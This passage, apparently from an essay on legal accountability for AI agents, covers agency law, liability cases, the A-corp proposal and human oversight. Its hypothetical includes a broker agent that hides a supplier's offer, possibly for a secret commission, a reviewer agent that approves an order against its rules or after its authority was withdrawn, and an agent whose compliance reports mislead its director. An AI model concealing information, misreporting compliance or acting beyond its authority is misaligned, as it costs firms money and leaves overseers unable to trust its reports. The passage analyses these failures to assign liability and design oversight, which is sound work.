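| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
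|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or logs | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before the consequential act | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery after a wrong act | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an act | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

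Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one source. The sample is not representative because Shi and DiFranzo chose sources that describe their systems in detail. One person did all the coding. Companies may have safeguards they don't publish, and a research paper about tool use has little reason to discuss complaints. The counts therefore show what outsiders can find out about these systems, not how many lack a remedy.

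A complete log may contain employees' messages and customers' data and still not show which instruction authorised an order. Shi and DiFranzo recommend keeping one record for each consequential act, with its own identifier and a separate view for each audience. An auditor might see the versions of the rules and the credentials used, while a supplier whose offer was rejected would see only what happened to that offer.

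### Attributing the act to a principal

When a human purchasing agent signs a contract, agency law usually makes the employer a party to it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, describes agency as a relationship between two persons in which one agrees that the other will act on its behalf and under its control, and the other consents. A program can't consent or owe loyalty in the legal sense, and it has no money of its own to pay damages. The Restatement therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is generally not a legal agent, however much autonomy it has.

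This doesn't make its contracts void. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows two parties' programs to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the programs' actions. The buyer's order binds the firm much as if the firm had typed it itself.

An instrument that exceeds its instructions is a harder case. For human agents, courts use the doctrine of *apparent authority*, which binds a principal if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal did. In the noon case, the firm had withdrawn the reviewer's authority but left its login working. If the firm had told suppliers to ship whenever they received an approval number from its system, a supplier that got one at 12:05 would have a strong argument for payment, even though the approval was invalid under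 the firm's own rules. A message from the broker claiming to speak for the firm would not be enough on its own, because the supplier's belief would then come from something the broker did, not the firm.

The doctrine was made for people, but a court can reach a similar result by treating the system's output as the firm's own statement. A Canadian tribunal did much the same in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, although the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

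The case is often cited for more than it decided. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, whose rulings don't bind other courts, found that the airline had carelessly given a customer false information, but it did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract its operator never wanted.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when employers used them. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed over part of their hiring decisions to it. The legal agent in this theory was the company rather than the program. The ruling did not establish that Workday had discriminated, but it suggests that a vendor can have duties of its own when its product takes over a role.

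An older case shows how courts may assess knowledge when a program makes the trade. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a fault on a currency exchange led one firm's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that the exchange had no right to do so. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended. They could do this because the program followed fixed rules. Nobody at the laptop supplier wrote a rule that produced the $18,000 offer, so a court applying the same test might find no relevant state of mind.

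### Giving the agents a legal entity of their own

Some lawyers would place duties on the agents as well. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) first points out a problem with the proposal that AI agents should refuse to break the law. Laws impose duties on persons, and agents are not legal persons, so strictly speaking they currently have no law to follow.

Arbel and colleagues argue that holding only principals liable would be like holding a supermarket chain liable for a murder by an employee and letting the employee go free. The chain may be unable to predict or prevent the murder, while the employee can simply choose not to commit it. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans own and AI agents run. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that an A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be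 sued, and that its human owners would have to be publicly recorded. An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried its digital certificate.

The A-corp's owners provide thin identity, and thick identity is supposed to develop over time. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both, so those in charge of it have a reason to share its certificate only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose these agents badly run out of resources. An A-corp that expects to pay damages should also take precautions, because damages would use up its resources.

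The argument depends on agents responding to losses as a cautious business would, but in the Cournot experiment it was unclear whether the agents responded to the fines or to the accompanying advice. An A-corp may also have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If the broker were an A-corp with $500 in its account, it could not compensate the firm for a loss of several thousand dollars, and the owners would be liable only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The law would need to require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, because otherwise A-corps might protect owners from liability better than they protect outsiders from harm.

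### Deployer, developer or platform

For now, liability has to fall on people and companies. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the legal frameworks now being prepared assume a single agent, but one request may pass through specialised agents from several companies. Three kinds of company are obvious candidates for liability.

The deployer puts the agent into the role, chooses the task, sets the limits, profits from the work and deals with the outsiders whom the agent may harm. An injured party can usually find the deployer. A deployer that has to pay for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to keep the agent away from tasks it does badly. But the deployer can't inspect or repair the model, and it may be a small firm with no bargaining power over its vendor.

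The developer can fix a fault once for everyone. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 1,000 firms $300 a year, and a repair would cost $50,000. No single firm would pay for the repair, but a developer that had to cover the combined $300,000 loss would. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every role or know each firm's security specification, and its contracts will often limit what it owes to business customers. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, treats software as a product. However, it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover the firm's wasted money.

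The platform may have information that the other parties lack. A marketplace that carries every message could detect that a broker received three offers and passed on only two, and it could withhold payment until someone explained the difference. It could also refuse agents without an identifiable principal. But a platform that is liable for every agent will exclude many harmless ones, and it can cite liability as a respectable reason for the kind of veto that worries Zhang and Xu. In an open environment, there may be no platform to sue.

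Outsiders are probably best served if the deployer answers to them first and can then recover money from the developer and the platform according to their share of the fault. A supplier with an unpaid bill should not have to work out whether the buyer's model, the buyer's instructions or a marketplace's software caused the problem. This works only if the deployer has enough money or insurance, and if its contracts let it claim against them.

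### The humans in charge

Companies act through people, and someone at the firm decided to let an agent review orders. That person can't read every message without losing the benefit of the agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that much of oversight has to happen before the agent acts. The person in charge sets out the rules, constraints and values the agent must respect, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person inspects what happened and revises these instructions.

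On this view, the duty comes with the human's role. A manager who delegates to an experienced employee can rely on shared training and office habits, and can ask whether the employee understands why a rule matters. An AI agent may have none of that background. If the finance director cares about encryption because the firm handles medical records, she has to write that down, along with what the reviewer should do when a data sheet doesn't mention the chip.

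If something goes wrong anyway, Baum and colleagues hold her *strictly answerable*. She owes those affected an explanation and reasons for her choices even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This moral claim doesn't imply that she must pay damages or deserves blame, but it does rule out the reply that the agent decided and nobody else has anything to explain.

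They identify four places where oversight can break down, and the missing chip could have resulted from a failure at any of them. The director may have left encryption out of the instructions (specification). She may have asked for "secure laptops", which the software turned into a check for antivirus programs (translation). The reviewer may have had the right rule and ignored it (compliance). Earlier orders may also have had the same fault, and nobody checked them (inspection). The director has the most to explain in the first and last cases.

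One objection is that the arrangement creates an illusion of control. A director might write forty pages of rules, receive a report that the agent complied, and never learn that it had misread half of them. Test orders with planted flaws, which can also expose a careless reviewer, would give her some evidence that her rules have an effect. Luck also matters, because two directors could write the same instructions and only one might ever have a bad order to explain.

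### Remedies for people outside the deal

People can receive an explanation and still not get their money back. The buying firm has contracts with the brokerage and the supplier, so it at least knows where to complain. People who never dealt with the agent may not know that it exists. When an agent changes a group booking, for instance, only one of the travellers gave it the instruction.

The sources Shi and DiFranzo reviewed often mentioned effects on third parties but rarely described a remedy. Only one gave a clear way to contest an act, and it was a general work on making AI contestable, not an account of an agent in use. Many systems can retry a failed step, but a retry doesn't undo anything outside the system, and retrying a mistaken refund may pay it twice. Restoring an old version of a file also won't recall an email.

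Shi and DiFranzo follow each act through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. A firm can use this list before deployment to decide where a human should step in. A light check may be enough for an order that can be cancelled free for a week, but if the supplier starts engraving the laptops within an hour, the careful check has to come before the order.

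At the last stage, outsiders need a notice that an agent acted, an identifier for the act, a named organisation that will review complaints, and evidence that is kept until they learn of the act. A complaints address on a website provides none of these by itself. The employee who reads the complaint also needs the power to change the result.

### The faulty laptops

In the faulty purchase, the supplier specified an exact model and promised nothing about encryption. The firm paid $18,000 for the laptops and can resell them for $15,000, but equivalent machines with the chip now cost $19,800. Replacing the laptops would bring its total spending to 18,000 − 15,000 + 19,800 = $22,800, which is $3,600 more than the $19,200 it would have paid under the hidden offer.

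An error is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. The firm would not own the laptops if the buyer had rejected them or the reviewer had refused the order, so both errors were causes. They may have had a common origin if the two agents share a model. But a refusal by the reviewer would have saved only the $3,000 lost on resale. The reviewer didn't know about the hidden offer, so the firm might still have paid $19,800 later.

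The broker's part is less certain. The buyer had already overlooked the missing chip, so it might have preferred the $18,000 laptops even if it had seen both offers. The firm can test this if it has kept the buyer's model and inputs. If the firm reruns the choice 100 times with both offers and the buyer picks the laptops with the chip in 30 runs, the broker's omission removed a 30% chance of a good purchase but more likely than not made no difference.

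The duties are clearer. The buyer had to find laptops that met the specification, the reviewer had to check them against it, and the broker had to pass on every offer. All three failed to do this, regardless of how much each failure affected the outcome. The supplier contributed to the loss, since there would have been no purchase without its offer, but it delivered exactly what it had offered. If it had written "meets your specification", it would have broken a promise, and the firm could probably have rejected the laptops or claimed compensation.

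Liability depends on both of these findings and on the applicable law and contracts. The reviewer held the role when it approved the order, so its approval was valid, unlike the one at 12:05. The firm therefore owes the supplier $18,000.

| Party | Did it contribute to the loss? | Did it breach a duty? | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying firm, through its buyer and reviewer | Yes | Yes, under its own rules | Owes the price and bears most of the loss |
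| Supplier of the delivered laptops | Yes | No | None |
| Brokerage | Possibly, with a chance of 30% | Yes | Depends on how the court treats an uncertain cause |
| Developer of the reviewer's model | Yes, if a flaw in the model caused the approval | Only if it promised or owed a reliable check | Probably little, given usual contract terms |

If a court requires the firm to prove that the broker's omission probably caused the loss, the firm recovers nothing for it. Some legal systems compensate for a lost chance, which here would come to 30% of $3,600, or $1,080. If the brokerage was acting for the firm and secretly took a commission from the winning supplier, a common-law court may order it to hand over the commission even if the firm can't prove any loss.

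The supplier whose offer disappeared lost a 30% chance of a $19,200 sale. It may have a claim if the marketplace's rules require brokers to pass on every offer; otherwise it may not. Either way, it doesn't know that anything happened. The firm's audit found the offer, but the firm has no obvious duty to tell a supplier it never dealt with. A marketplace could let suppliers find out by numbering every offer and letting each seller look up whether the buyer received it.
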